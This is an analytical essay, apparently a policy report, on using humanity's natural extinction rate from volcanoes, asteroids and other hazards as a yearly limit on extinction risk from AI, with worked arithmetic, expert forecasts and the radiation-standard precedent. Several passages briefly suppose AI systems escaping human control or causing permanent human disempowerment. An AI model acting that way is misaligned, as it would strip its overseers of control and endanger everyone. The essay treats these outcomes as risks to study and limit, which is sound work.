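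This evidence does not rule out a short, severe disaster followed by a quick recovery, since many climate records average over decades. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore find the genetics of other great apes more convincing. Humans could have studied this question even if gorillas or chimpanzees had been harmed, so the selection effect does not bias those species' records. Most great apes show no population crash around the time of the Toba eruption, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans. Toba is on Sumatra, so an effect on the local orangutans would not be surprising.

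A high *q* for super-eruptions is implausible, because the largest one in 2 million years caused no detectable losses in most of our close relatives. But this evidence can't distinguish a *q* of 1 in 50 from a *q* of 1 in 50,000, and a *q* of 1 in 50 would make super-eruptions the largest item in the sum.

### Ord's totals

The most widely quoted total comes from *The Precipice* (2020) by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who co-wrote the 2019 survival paper. For each of many dangers, Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He gave about 1 in 10,000 for supervolcanoes, a figure confirmed in the book's *Errata*. He gave 1 in a million for asteroids and comets and 1 in a billion for stellar explosions. New Space Economy reports that his total for all natural causes is also about 1 in 10,000, so supervolcanoes make up nearly all of it.

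The total is 1 in a million per year, and the figure for asteroids and comets is 1 in 100 million, the same as Russell's limit. These figures cover all existential catastrophes, which Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That includes extinction, a collapse from which survivors never recover, and a permanent dystopia. For supervolcanoes, his working assumption was that direct extinction and collapse contribute similar amounts, which implies an extinction risk of around 1 in 2 million per year.

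Ord's corrections also show how rough the inputs are. The book originally gave the frequency of Toba-sized eruptions as one every 80,000 years, when the central estimate was one every 800,000. The uncertainty range runs from one every 60,000 years to one every 6 million. Ord writes that his risk estimate of 1 in 10,000 did not change, because he had derived it from the correct figure. At one every 800,000 years, the chance of a Toba-sized eruption in a century is 1 in 8,000. If only eruptions of that size mattered, his estimate would require four out of five of them to end in existential catastrophe, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence from Toba. Presumably he also counted smaller eruptions, or allowed for the possibility that large ones are more frequent.

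Ord asked readers to treat his numbers as the right order of magnitude, and thought each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an online review, questions whether anyone can be that precise about such events, and suggests that the estimates might be off by a factor of 10 to 50. A commenter pointed out that Ord seems to have rounded to powers of ten. If so, an estimate in the right order of magnitude is off by a factor of at most the square root of ten, about 3.2, and the factor of 3 may only restate his claim about the order of magnitude.

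According to the EA Forum's page on supervolcanoes, he and his colleagues also recommend improving the "very rough estimates" of how often they erupt and modelling volcanic winters to find what size of eruption could plausibly threaten humanity. Until someone does that modelling, any value of *q* for supervolcanoes will be a matter of opinion.

### Estimates in the trillionths

Other people have reached far lower figures from similar evidence. Vasco Grilo's Effective Altruism Forum post *Supervolcanoes tail risk has been exaggerated* puts the annual extinction risk at 3.4 in 100 trillion from supervolcanoes and 2.2 in 100 trillion from asteroids and comets. The asteroid and comet figure is more than 400,000 times lower than Ord's, although Ord's covers more than extinction.

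Grilo relied on a 2024 climate study by McGraw and colleagues. A large eruption leaves sulphate droplets high in the atmosphere, which cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. When an eruption releases more sulphur, the droplets grow larger, so they reflect less sunlight for their mass and fall out sooner. McGraw and colleagues concluded that cooling was unlikely to exceed 1.5 °C however much sulphur an eruption released, though their most pessimistic assumption allows about 5 °C. Grilo used the pessimistic case and estimated the yearly chance of an eruption that cools the surface by at least 5 °C at 3.4 in 100 million. His estimate of the yearly extinction risk is exactly a million times lower, so he in effect assumed that such an eruption had a one in a million chance of killing everyone.

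Ord's estimate is about fifteen million times Grilo's, mostly because of the difference in *q*. Suppose Ord had only Toba-sized eruptions in mind. These are about 37 times as frequent as Grilo's 5 °C eruptions. To reach an extinction risk of 1 in 2 million per year, their *q* would have to be 0.4, which is 400,000 times Grilo's.

A volcanologist replying to Grilo's post agreed that eruptions were extremely unlikely to cause extinction by themselves, but objected to the calculation. The models still omit effects such as those of water and halogens. Tree rings suggest that an eruption around the year 540, smaller than a super-eruption, cooled some northern summers by more than 1.5 °C. A super-eruption may also last for years and release its sulphur in stages, which would affect the size of the droplets the sulphur forms. The volcanologist called it "deeply unscientific" to put a number on how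 societies would react.

Grilo answered that he had used the 5 °C case, so an error in the 1.5 °C limit would not change his result much. He also argued that the more disasters have to coincide to cause extinction, the less likely extinction becomes. He pointed to the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which was about a hundredth the size of Toba. It killed about 71,000 people directly. Even three times that many deaths would have been only 0.02 percent of the people alive at the time.

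He is probably right that most of humanity's worst cases would leave survivors. Food reserves would last about six months, so a long volcanic winter could starve billions, but if even one person in ten thousand lived, 800,000 people would remain. His final figure is much too confident, though. It implies that only one in a million eruptions severe enough to cool the planet by 5 °C would kill everyone, and no existing evidence could support such precision. The chance that the model or the assumption about *q* is badly wrong is far greater than 1 in 30 trillion.

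### Hazards the sum leaves out

Natural pandemics are missing from both the 2019 list of event frequencies and Ord's natural total. Ord gave them a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century, the same as supervolcanoes, but he classed them as a future risk because travel and medicine have changed how diseases spread. Including them would double his natural total to about 1 in 500,000 per year.

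It is hard to decide whether pandemics belong in the natural rate. A disease can jump from wild animals without any laboratory involvement, but Baum observes that a larger human population has more contact with wildlife and that factory farms create new opportunities for infection. He also considers past outbreaks a poor guide, because a disease that killed a small, isolated group may have left no archaeological trace.

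Fan and colleagues estimated the chance of a pandemic that kills at least 0.1 percent of the world's population at 1.6 percent per year. COVID-19 appears to have passed that level, with an estimated 12.7 million deaths by January 2022. If 1 in 16,000 such pandemics caused extinction, they would add an extinction risk of 1 in a million per year. But extinction would require a disease that reached almost every community on Earth and killed or sterilised almost everyone it infected. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population, and nobody has described a credible way for a natural disease to cause extinction on its own.

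Solar superflares might be another omission. Lingam and Loeb proposed in 2017 that these extreme flares could cause mass extinctions by destroying the ozone layer, about once every 20 million years. Adding this rate to the worst-case sum would raise it from 1 in 4.7 million to 1 in 3.8 million. But they took the rate from the fossil record of mass extinctions and then showed that observations of Sun-like stars were consistent with it. Some of those extinctions had other causes that the sum already includes, so adding that rate would count them twice. It is also unclear whether the Sun can produce flares of that size.

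### Natural hazards in a modern civilisation

Baum thinks researchers have underrated natural risk by concentrating on the hazards and neglecting the people they strike. He distinguishes the hazard from exposure (who is in its way) and vulnerability (how much it harms them). The hazards have probably changed little in 200,000 years, because it would be an odd coincidence if they had intensified just as civilisation arose, but exposure and vulnerability have changed enormously.

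Severe solar storms did no harm for nearly all of human history, but one could now damage power grids, satellites and pipelines. A storm in 1859 disrupted telegraph systems, and researchers estimate that storms of that strength occur every 100 to 500 years. Some studies estimate that a repeat would cause trillions of dollars in losses and that recovery would take years. Stronger storms struck in 660 BCE, 775 CE and 994 CE. Baum points out that nobody has explicitly studied whether such a storm could end civilisation, and does not claim that it would.

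Natural events can also set off man-made ones. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with American missile-warning radar in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it before an attack. Baum counted seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an object from space entered the atmosphere and prompted some military reaction. Objects that explode with the force of a nuclear weapon arrive every few years or decades. If one arrived every ten years, and 1 in 100,000 of them caused a nuclear war that killed everyone, the extinction risk would be 1 in a million per year, several times the worst-case sum. The 1 in 100,000 is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real chance, but even a tiny chance could add more risk than all large asteroids combined.

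That risk is hard to classify because it involves both a natural object and man-made missiles. Baum sees no meaningful distinction in such a case and suggests that researchers could stop dividing risks into natural and man-made altogether. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues keep the division but admit that some cases fall on the boundary. If an otherwise harmless meteor leads to extinction because people built nuclear weapons, it makes more sense to attribute the extra risk to the weapons. Otherwise the natural rate would rise whenever people built something dangerous, and any limit based on that rate would become looser.

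Baum's argument is stronger for collapse than for extinction. He expects collapse to be more likely than extinction in nearly every scenario he considers, and he calls his conclusions about the size of the risk tentative. One way he suggests extinction could become more likely is hypothetical, since it requires a future population with no subsistence farmers and a disaster that only subsistence farmers could survive. He also acknowledges that civilisation has lowered some risks. His argument is a good reason to distrust a precise natural rate, but it does not show that the extinction rate has risen.

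### How surveys and technology change the rate

The current risk from asteroids is well below the long-run average because astronomers have searched for them. In 1998 the US Congress gave NASA ten years to find 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids and comets larger than 1 km, in an effort called Spaceguard. Early in the search, Scientific American reported that astronomers had found just over 700, about 75 percent of the expected total. It calculated that the undiscovered ones still amounted to an average of 1,000 deaths per year, because a rare impact could kill so many people. Big Think now puts the share found at 93 percent, and at more than 98 percent for objects of 10 km or more.

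Astronomers can calculate the paths of the asteroids they have found, and none is heading for Earth, so nearly all the risk over the next century comes from objects they haven't found. *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects* (Newberry, 2021) states that detection has significantly improved the estimate of the risk of an impact over the next century. For asteroids larger than 1 km, the average chance of a strike per century is about 1 in 5,000, but Ord puts the chance for the coming century at 1 in 120,000.

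The same reasoning applies to asteroids large enough to threaten extinction. The estimated risk of a strike before Spaceguard was about 1 in 200 million per year, according to Big Think. If astronomers have found 98 percent of these asteroids and ruled them out as threats, the risk from the remaining 2 percent is about 1 in 10 billion per year. In the worst-case sum, removing 93 percent of the risk from asteroids of 5 km or more lowers the total from 1 in 4.7 million to about 1 in 17 million.

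Comets are harder to rule out. Those with long orbits spend most of their time far from the Sun, where telescopes can't see them, and may arrive with little warning. Salotti thinks giant long-period comets could be the greatest threat of this kind. He expects a long warning for an asteroid 100 km across, and suggests people would probably have time to settle on other planets. This is optimistic, since nobody has yet lived on another planet.

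Deflection could lower the risk further. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about 32 minutes. A 5 km asteroid would have around 30,000 times the mass, so the test is far from showing that engineers could deflect one. Baum notes that the same technology could in principle steer a harmless asteroid towards Earth, though anyone wanting to cause harm would have easier ways.

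Ice ages have returned roughly every 100,000 years, and humans have survived only one or two full cycles, none of them with a modern civilisation. Greenhouse gas emissions will probably delay the next ice age by 30,000 to 500,000 years, although the warming they cause is itself dangerous. The natural rate for the coming century therefore depends partly on what people have already done. For example, a limit based on the current risk from 10 km asteroids would be at least fifty times stricter than one based on the estimate before Spaceguard.

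## Turning an estimate into a limit

Even if scientists agreed on the natural extinction rate, a regulator who wanted to apply it to AI would still have to decide whether to use an upper bound or a best estimate, whether the limit covers total risk or only the risk AI adds, over what period to count the risk, how to divide the allowance among developers, and which disasters count. Russell leaves most of these questions open in his public remarks, and the answers can make a limit based on the same natural rate thousands of times stricter or looser.

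### Ceilings and allowances

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues wanted to know whether natural or man-made dangers threaten humanity more. Overstating the natural extinction rate was the cautious choice for that comparison, so they ignored any way that technology, a large population and a wide habitat might have made modern people safer. A man-made risk above even their loosest ceiling, 1 in 14,000 per year, almost certainly exceeds the true natural rate. Their example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars ended in extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the ceiling.

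The same ceiling is no longer cautious when used as an allowance for AI, because overstating natural risk now lets developers impose more risk. If the true natural rate is 1 in a million per year, a limit of 1 in 10,000 lets AI add a hundred times as much risk as nature does. If the true rate is 1 in 100 million, the limit lets AI add ten thousand times as much. A limit of 1 in 10,000 is hard to defend even as a ceiling on natural risk, since the natural rate is almost guaranteed to be below 1 in 14,000. Rounding 1 in 14,000 up to 1 in 10,000 raises the allowance by 40 percent.

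A limit set at the ceiling is also looser when people know less. Starting the human record from the older fossils in Morocco lowers the ceiling by more than a third, so their discovery would have cut the permitted risk from AI by the same proportion, even though people learned nothing about AI from it.

A ceiling can show that an AI system breaks the rule, but not that it obeys it. An AI risk of 1 in 1,000 per year is above every ceiling in the survival record, so it must exceed the natural rate. An AI risk of 1 in 50,000 per year is below the loosest ceiling but might still be twenty times the natural rate. To show that a system obeys the rule, a regulator would need a floor, a value the natural rate is very unlikely to fall below. The survival record supplies none, because a rate of zero fits it best. A list of hazards might supply one. If Baum is right that nobody would survive a nearby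 stellar explosion, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts alone put the floor at about 1 in 60 million per year. But Ord's figure for stellar explosions works out at 1 in 100 billion per year, so that floor is in dispute.

A limit meant to match nature is better set at the average of all the rates that remain plausible, weighted by how plausible each one is. That average is the chance that natural causes will end humanity next year, given what people now know. If each power of ten between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000 is assumed equally likely at the start, the average after 200,000 years of survival is about 1 in 1.1 million. This is well above the median of 1 in 6 million because the few high rates that remain plausible raise the average. If all rates are assumed equally likely at the start, the average is 1 in 200,000. On this approach, 1 in a million is a reasonable limit and 1 in 10,000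 is not, while 1 in 100 million would need much firmer evidence that the big natural hazards leave survivors.

### Added risk and total risk

The rule permits a doubling of extinction risk. At a natural rate of 1 in a million per year, this would cut the average wait for extinction from a million years to 500,000 and raise the chance of extinction within a century from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

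AI risk at the limit would double the total extinction risk only if the limit equals the true natural rate. If the true rate is 1 in a million and the limit is 1 in 10,000, AI risk at the limit would multiply the total by 101. If the limit is instead 1 in 100 million, it would raise the total by 1 percent, too little to measure.

How much a doubling of risk matters depends on how large the risk already is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends stating any added risk in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. By that reasoning, the limit has to be an absolute number, though "no more than nature" is a good way to explain it.

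A stricter reader could use the natural rate as a limit on the total extinction risk from AI and nature combined. AI would then have no allowance unless it made some natural hazard less deadly. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, expects that a superintelligence (a system much smarter than any human) could do so if it were aligned, meaning that its aims matched human ones. It might build defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes, or settle people on other planets so that the species would outlast the Earth. Even if AI removed every natural hazard, the risk it could add would be limited to the natural rate, which the looser reading allows from the start.

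AI could offset far more of its own risk by reducing man-made risks. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, opposes taking any chance of extinction but makes an exception for AI that convincingly lowers the overall risk, for example by helping the nuclear powers to disarm. In a year as dangerous as 1962, with a risk of 1 in 3,000, an AI that halved the danger would remove a risk of 1 in 6,000, about 170 times a limit of 1 in a million. A regulator who accepted that offset would be managing humanity's total extinction risk, and the natural rate would have little to do with the decision.

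The rule also doesn't account for other technologies. If AI may add as much extinction risk as nature poses, the makers of engineered viruses and the states that own nuclear weapons could ask for the same allowance. Four technologies that each added that much would raise the total risk to five times the natural rate.

Some extinction risks would exist without AI, and AI might only make them worse. For example, a terrorist might build a virus with or without a chatbot's help. Here Koessler and colleagues prefer to count only the increase that AI causes, which they call marginal risk, but they find it unclear which baseline to use. It could be a world without any current AI, or one that already contains competitors' systems. If companies may include the systems they expect competitors to build, each can justify acting recklessly by expecting the others to do the same. The natural extinction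 rate avoids part of this problem, because competitors' actions don't affect the chance of an asteroid impact. But it doesn't help determine how much of the risk of a man-made plague to attribute to AI.

### One-off gambles and yearly rates

A yearly rate suits a constant danger such as asteroid strikes, whose probability hardly changes from one year to the next. AI risk might work differently. McAleese borrows a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* between state risks, which build up for as long as people remain in a vulnerable situation, and step risks, which spike during or just after a single event. He treats the creation of the first superintelligence as a step risk. He argues that the total risk would probably stop rising afterwards, either because the catastrophe had happened or because an aligned superintelligence could prevent all later ones. The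 second reason is optimistic because it assumes that the first superintelligence could stop every later danger, including other AI systems, and that people would let it.

Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, similarly distinguishes risks that make sense per year from risks tied to a one-time event, such as the invention of a technology. The paper therefore gathers separate estimates for ten years, for fifty years and per event. A one-time risk has no natural yearly rate, so comparing it with a yearly limit requires choosing a period to spread it over.

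Suppose the first deployment of a superintelligence carries a single 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction and no risk afterwards. That equals 10 years of permitted risk under a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, 1,000 years under a limit of 1 in a million, and 100,000 years under a limit of 1 in 100 million. If only the year of deployment counts, the risk exceeds the three limits by factors of 10, 1,000 and 100,000. If the developer may average it over a century, it comes to 1 in 100,000 per year, which meets the loosest limit and exceeds the other two. Any one-time risk meets these limits if the averaging period is long enough, and even a 10 percent chance of extinction meets the limit of 1 in a million when averaged over 100,000 years.

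A government that let a company use up 1,000 years of risk allowance in one gamble would be using the allowance of people who do not exist yet, and it could not stop its successors from taking further risks. The people alive at deployment would also bear the whole gamble. At a natural rate of 1 in a million a year, a person who lives for 80 years faces about a 1 in 12,500 chance of seeing humanity end. A 1 in 1,000 gamble exposes that person to more than twelve times as much risk at once. A human lifetime is therefore about the longest period that would be fair to them. It would cap a one-off gamble at 1 in 125 under the loosest of the three limits, 1 in 12,500 under the middle one and 1 in 1.25 million under Russell's.

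Other industries use different periods. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing at most once in a billion flight-hours, whereas nuclear regulators count by the reactor-year. An aircraft that flew all year at the aviation limit would have a 1 in 114,000 chance of such a failure. That is looser than a limit of 1 in a million per year, even though one in a billion looks a thousand times stricter. Koessler and colleagues note that a shorter period calls for a stricter limit, because it covers a smaller part of the risk. They suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies, whose business runs on a yearly cycle, but warn that a terrorist might need several years to develop a biological weapon, so a 12-month count would miss the resulting deaths.

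An AI system that escaped human control might also take years to cause its worst harm. A regulator could handle this delay by counting all later harm from a system toward the year the company releases it. The allowance would then apply to release decisions, which a regulator can block, rather than to calendar years.

### Converting a forecast

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, estimated the chance that AI kills everyone over a stated period. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* quotes him: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He gave this as his own view, not Anthropic's. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that he was publicly backing Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

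To compare that with a yearly limit, find the steady yearly risk *p* that adds up to 10 percent over ten years:

1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.1, so *p* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

This is about 1 percent per year. The table sets it beside the three candidate limits, together with the 1 in 1,000 gamble.

| Limit per year | Years of allowance used by a single 1 in 1,000 gamble | How far a steady 1 percent per year exceeds the limit |
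|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 100 times |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 10,000 times |
| 1 in 100 million | 100,000 | 1 million times |

Hubinger said "greater than", so these multiples are minimums if he is right. He would have to be overstating the danger a hundredfold for AI to meet even the loosest limit, and a millionfold for it to meet Russell's. Axios explains that people inside the AI companies can use a figure like 10 percent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. How far to trust such figures is a separate problem.

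The 1 percent per year is only an average, and Hubinger evidently doesn't expect the risk to be steady, since he also said that the risk from today's models is low. Suppose all of the 10 percent falls in the last three years of the decade, so that the risk is zero for seven years and then about 3.5 percent per year. A regulator who checked each year's risk against a limit of 1 in a million would find no violation for seven years, and then a risk nearly 35,000 times the limit, from systems that companies had spent those seven years building. This is another reason to count the risk against the decision that creates it.

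Other forecasts are harder to convert. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several beside Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without naming a period. That would be 6.7 percent per year over ten years, or 0.7 percent per year over a hundred. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. That is 33 percent per year, not the 23 percent you get by dividing 70 by three, because simple division is accurate only for small risks. To compare his forecast with a limit, we would also need to know how likely he thinks that condition is and how high he thinks the risk would be otherwise.

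### Dividing the allowance

A limit on the total risk from AI has to be divided among systems before a developer can apply it to its own. If the limit is 1 in a million per year and 20 frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) are running at once, equal shares give each model 1 in 20 million. Under Russell's figure, each would get 1 in 2 billion. If developers instead applied the full limit to each model, each would get 20 times its share, and the total would be 1 in 50,000 per year.

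Some regulators already divide limits in this way. The American aerospace industry used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches. In 2016 a single limit of 1 in 10,000 replaced them. Koessler and colleagues point out that the total barely changed, since the three limits added up to 90 in a million, which is close to 1 in 10,000. A limit with a narrower scope has to be stricter to permit the same overall risk, so a natural-rate limit is hard to interpret without knowing whether it covers a model, a company, a country or the world.

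Engineers could divide it further. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for estimating an AI system's risk continuously while it runs, has a formal risk budget for each system, made up of separate budgets for its data, its hardware and its models:

*B* = *B*(data) + *B*(hardware) + *B*(models)

The system is acceptable if its total risk stays within the budget *B*. If three components share a budget of 1 in 20 million equally, each is allowed a risk of 1 in 60 million. But no existing test could distinguish a risk of 1 in 60 million from one of 1 in 60,000.

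Equal shares are also a questionable way to divide the world's allowance. A small model for translating recipes and an agent with access to power grids would get the same room. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests one way to tell them apart. Modelled on the Basel rules, which require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets, it would have a coordinator score each model as

score = *C* × *A* × *R*

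where *C* is the computing power that went into training the model, *A* is its autonomy and *R* is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, with 1 set by the most autonomous and the most widely used systems so far. The proposal uses the score to decide how large a safety buffer each company needs, but a regulator could use it to divide an allowance too.

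Suppose two models used the same computing power. One scores 1 for both autonomy and reach, while the other scores 0.5 and 0.2, which makes its total a tenth as large. If the regulator divides a limit of 1 in a million in proportion to these totals, the first model gets about 1 in 1.1 million and the second about 1 in 11 million. The more dangerous model is allowed ten times as much risk, which matches the difference in their scores but gives companies a reason to make their models more powerful. Equal shares would force the maker of the more dangerous model to do most of the safety work.

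The scores could help to split an allowance, but they could not show whether the industry as a whole was keeping to it. The most autonomous system always counts as 1, so if every company's models became equally more autonomous, every value of *A* would stay the same. The proposal's minimum value of *R* for any highly capable model is worth copying. It prevents a company from treating a model as harmless because it runs only in an isolated test environment.

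It is not clear who would divide the limit among developers. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators, rather than companies, the most legitimate people to set limits on AI risk, and call for a public discussion of how much risk society will accept. But no regulator has authority over every frontier developer. If the United States, China and the European Union each set a limit of 1 in a million for their own companies, the three limits would add up to 3 in a million, and a country that set none could use up the whole allowance by itself. An international body would have to decide how much a newcomer gets when existing developers already hold all the shares, and how to treat companies that split one model into ten versions to collect ten shares.

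Some of the risk can't be assigned to any single model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes competitive deployment among the possible causes of catastrophe, in which companies weaken their safeguards because they are racing one another. If 20 developers each kept their own model within 1 in 20 million but pushed one another into connecting those models to weapons and power stations too early, the total risk could be far above 1 in a million. A regulator would have to reserve part of the allowance for the risk created by the race.

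### Small gambles that add up

Dividing the allowance matters because small risks accumulate across developers and years. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if 3,000 molecular biologists know how to bring down civilisation, and each has a one in a million chance of doing so in a given year, the combined risk is about 3 in 1,000 per year, and civilisation has an even chance of ending within 231 years. The example concerns collapse, but the same arithmetic applies to extinction. At a natural rate of 1 in a million per year, humanity would have an even chance of lasting 693,000 years, but if 3,000 actors each added a risk equal to the natural rate, that period would fall to about 231 years.

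The essay on LessWrong takes accumulation further and concludes that nobody should accept any extinction risk. Its author reasons that someone who accepts one such gamble for its benefits will accept the next for the same reason, and that repeated gambles make extinction nearly certain. Promising to stop later doesn't help, because the same reasoning will postpone the stopping point each time. The author compares this to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. If each gamble carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, the chance of surviving falls below half after seven gambles and below 1 percent after 44.

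The calculation is right if every gamble carries the same risk, but the risk could change from one gamble to the next. If the first gamble is 10 percent and each later one is half as large as the one before, the chance of surviving all of them, however many there are, is about 81 percent. A commenter on the essay similarly objects that an AI company expects success to be the last gamble, because it would bring lasting safety. If so, accumulating risk is no reason to refuse the gamble, although a single 10 percent chance of extinction still exceeds every version of the natural-rate limit. The same commenter adds that a company may gamble because it expects its competitors to build the technology anyway.

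Taken literally, the essay's argument would also rule out the natural-rate limit, since a risk of 1 in a million per year makes extinction nearly certain if it continues for long enough. The same is true of any risk that never ends, including the natural rate itself, but a limit can control whether extinction takes centuries or hundreds of thousands of years. Accumulation is therefore a good reason to keep the limit low and set it for all developers together, but it doesn't show that the limit must be zero.

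### Outcomes other than extinction

Most quoted figures for AI risk cover more than extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" in such estimates generally also includes permanent loss of human control and the collapse of civilisation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean any of these.

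A 2023 survey, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked AI researchers how likely it is that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer from 1,321 researchers was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The question combines extinction with disempowerment and sets no time limit, so converting the answers into a yearly extinction rate requires assumptions about both. If the 5 percent referred only to extinction and covered 50 years, the rate would be about 1 in 1,000 per year. If extinction made up only a tenth of that 5 percent, the rate would be about 1 in 10,000 per year, which just meets the loosest of the three limits.

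Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from two other outcomes. Irreversible collapse means that people survive but permanently lose the ability to rebuild a civilisation with a future. Permanent disempowerment means that people lose any real influence over civilisation's direction, with no realistic way to regain it, even if they remain numerous and prosperous. The three can overlap, but evidence for one is not evidence for another, and each needs its own probability over a stated period. They point out that human populations are widely spread and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so anyone arguing that AI could destroy the world's institutions still has to explain how it would kill everyone left.

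No natural hazard permanently disempowers a species while leaving it alive and healthy, so the natural rate of that outcome is zero. A limit based on that rate would allow no added risk from AI. Russell avoids this by applying the extinction figure, 1 in 100 million, to losing control of AI, which assumes that losing control is as bad as extinction. Many people would agree, particularly if they expect loss of control to lead to extinction, but this is a value judgement that evidence from craters and fossils can't support.

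Collapse has natural causes, but humanity's long survival record gives almost no evidence of how often they would produce one. Humans have lasted 200,000 years, but farming societies have existed for only about 10,000 and industrial ones for about 250. Applying the same method to these shorter records, with the relative likelihood of 0.1 that gave 1 in 87,000 for extinction, produces a yearly ceiling on natural collapse of 1 in 4,300 for farming and about 1 in 110 for industry. The industrial ceiling is close to the yearly risk that Hubinger's forecast implies. A regulator who allowed AI that much yearly risk would permit about a 60 percent chance that it destroyed industrial civilisation within a century.

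Extinction can come long after the event that causes it. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish losing the ability to reproduce from extinction, because people would still be alive. If an AI-designed virus made everyone infertile in 2040, the last person might die in about 2150. A rule that counts extinction in the year it happens would not count this one against the AI systems of 2040.

Limiting only extinction also lets developers meet the limit without making AI safer. If AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a worldwide catastrophe and someone survives 99 percent of such catastrophes, the annual extinction risk is 1 in 100,000, ten times a limit of 1 in a million. A company could meet the limit by stocking enough remote shelters to raise that 99 percent to 99.9 percent. AI would still have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone outside the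 shelters.

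## Whether a risk nobody chose can justify one that some people choose

Every version of the limit so far assumes that nature's extinction rate is a fair standard for AI. That is a moral claim, which better estimates of the rate can't establish. Taking a safety limit from nature is an older idea than the worry about AI, and scientists had already argued over it when setting limits for radiation.

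### The radiation precedent

Everyone has always received a small dose of radiation from rocks, soil and outer space. In 1978 two American scientists proposed using this natural dose to decide how much more industry could add. One of them, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, later explained the reasoning in *Science and Its Limits*. He argued that natural radiation can't be very harmful because "in spite of its ubiquity, the race has survived". Nobody knows exactly what harm it does, and Weinberg thought nobody ever would. He reasoned that an addition that was small compared with the natural dose should therefore be acceptable, since no study could find its effects.

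Weinberg's co-author, Howard Adler, suggested defining "small" as the standard deviation of the natural dose, a measure of how far the dose typically departs from its average. That came to about 20 millirems (a unit of radiation dose) per year, a fifth of the average. The US Environmental Protection Agency used the same figure as its limit for the whole nuclear fuel cycle. In Sweden, Westermark proposed a similar rule for arsenic, chromium and beryllium, which also occur in nature, using a tenth of the natural level.

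Regulators badly wanted numbers like these. Baruch Fischhoff writes in *Acceptable Risk* that the acceptable level of risk is perhaps the most widely sought quantity in managing dangerous technologies. It gives designers a target, and a regulator who sets it can settle the dispute about values once instead of in every case. He and four colleagues had also examined rules like Adler's, which they called "natural standards", in a 1981 book.

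Basing limits on natural levels has problems unrelated to AI. An invented chemical has no natural level, so a natural standard would either forbid it or give no guidance. Choosing what fraction of the natural level to allow also takes judgement. Weinberg conceded that any such level "will always be somewhat arbitrary", and that science couldn't settle whether a tenfold safety margin was enough. He still preferred an arbitrary number to none, because he thought that without one people would argue for ever and only lawyers would benefit.

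The fact that nobody could detect a harm is a weak reason to accept it. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) compares an undetectable harm to pouring a little hot water into a lake. No thermometer would register the change, but we know from physics that the lake is warmer. He then imagines three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to 5 of the 1,000 people exposed to it. The first causes a liver cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, so doctors can identify every victim. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, so statisticians can see the extra cases but can't tell which patients they are. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10 to 10.5 percent, which is indistinguishable from chance variation. Each chemical makes the same number of people ill, so it would be odd to care about them only when a study can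 find them.

Undetectable harms can also be large. Hansson's rule of thumb is that studies of human populations reliably detect an increase in a disease only when it is about a tenth or more of the existing rate. If a disease kills 10 percent of people anyway, a substance could raise each person's lifetime risk of dying from it by 1 in 100 without anyone being able to tell. Adler's limit allowed a much smaller risk. Estimates from the 1980s put the lifetime cancer risk from an extra 20 millirems a year at about 1 in 10,000. If all 240 million Americans of that time had received the full amount, the radiation would have killed more than 300 of them a year, hidden among more than 400,000 other cancer deaths.

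An added extinction risk is harder to detect than any of these. There is only one humanity, so nobody can compare an exposed group with an unexposed one, and the only observable effect of the risk is the extinction itself.

The radiation proposal also had supporting evidence that an extinction limit lacks. Radiation from a reactor damages cells in much the same way as radiation from granite, so surviving the natural dose is evidence that a small extra dose is not very harmful. Surviving asteroids provides no evidence about AI. Russell's rule takes only the chance of extinction from nature and applies it to a hazard that has no natural counterpart.

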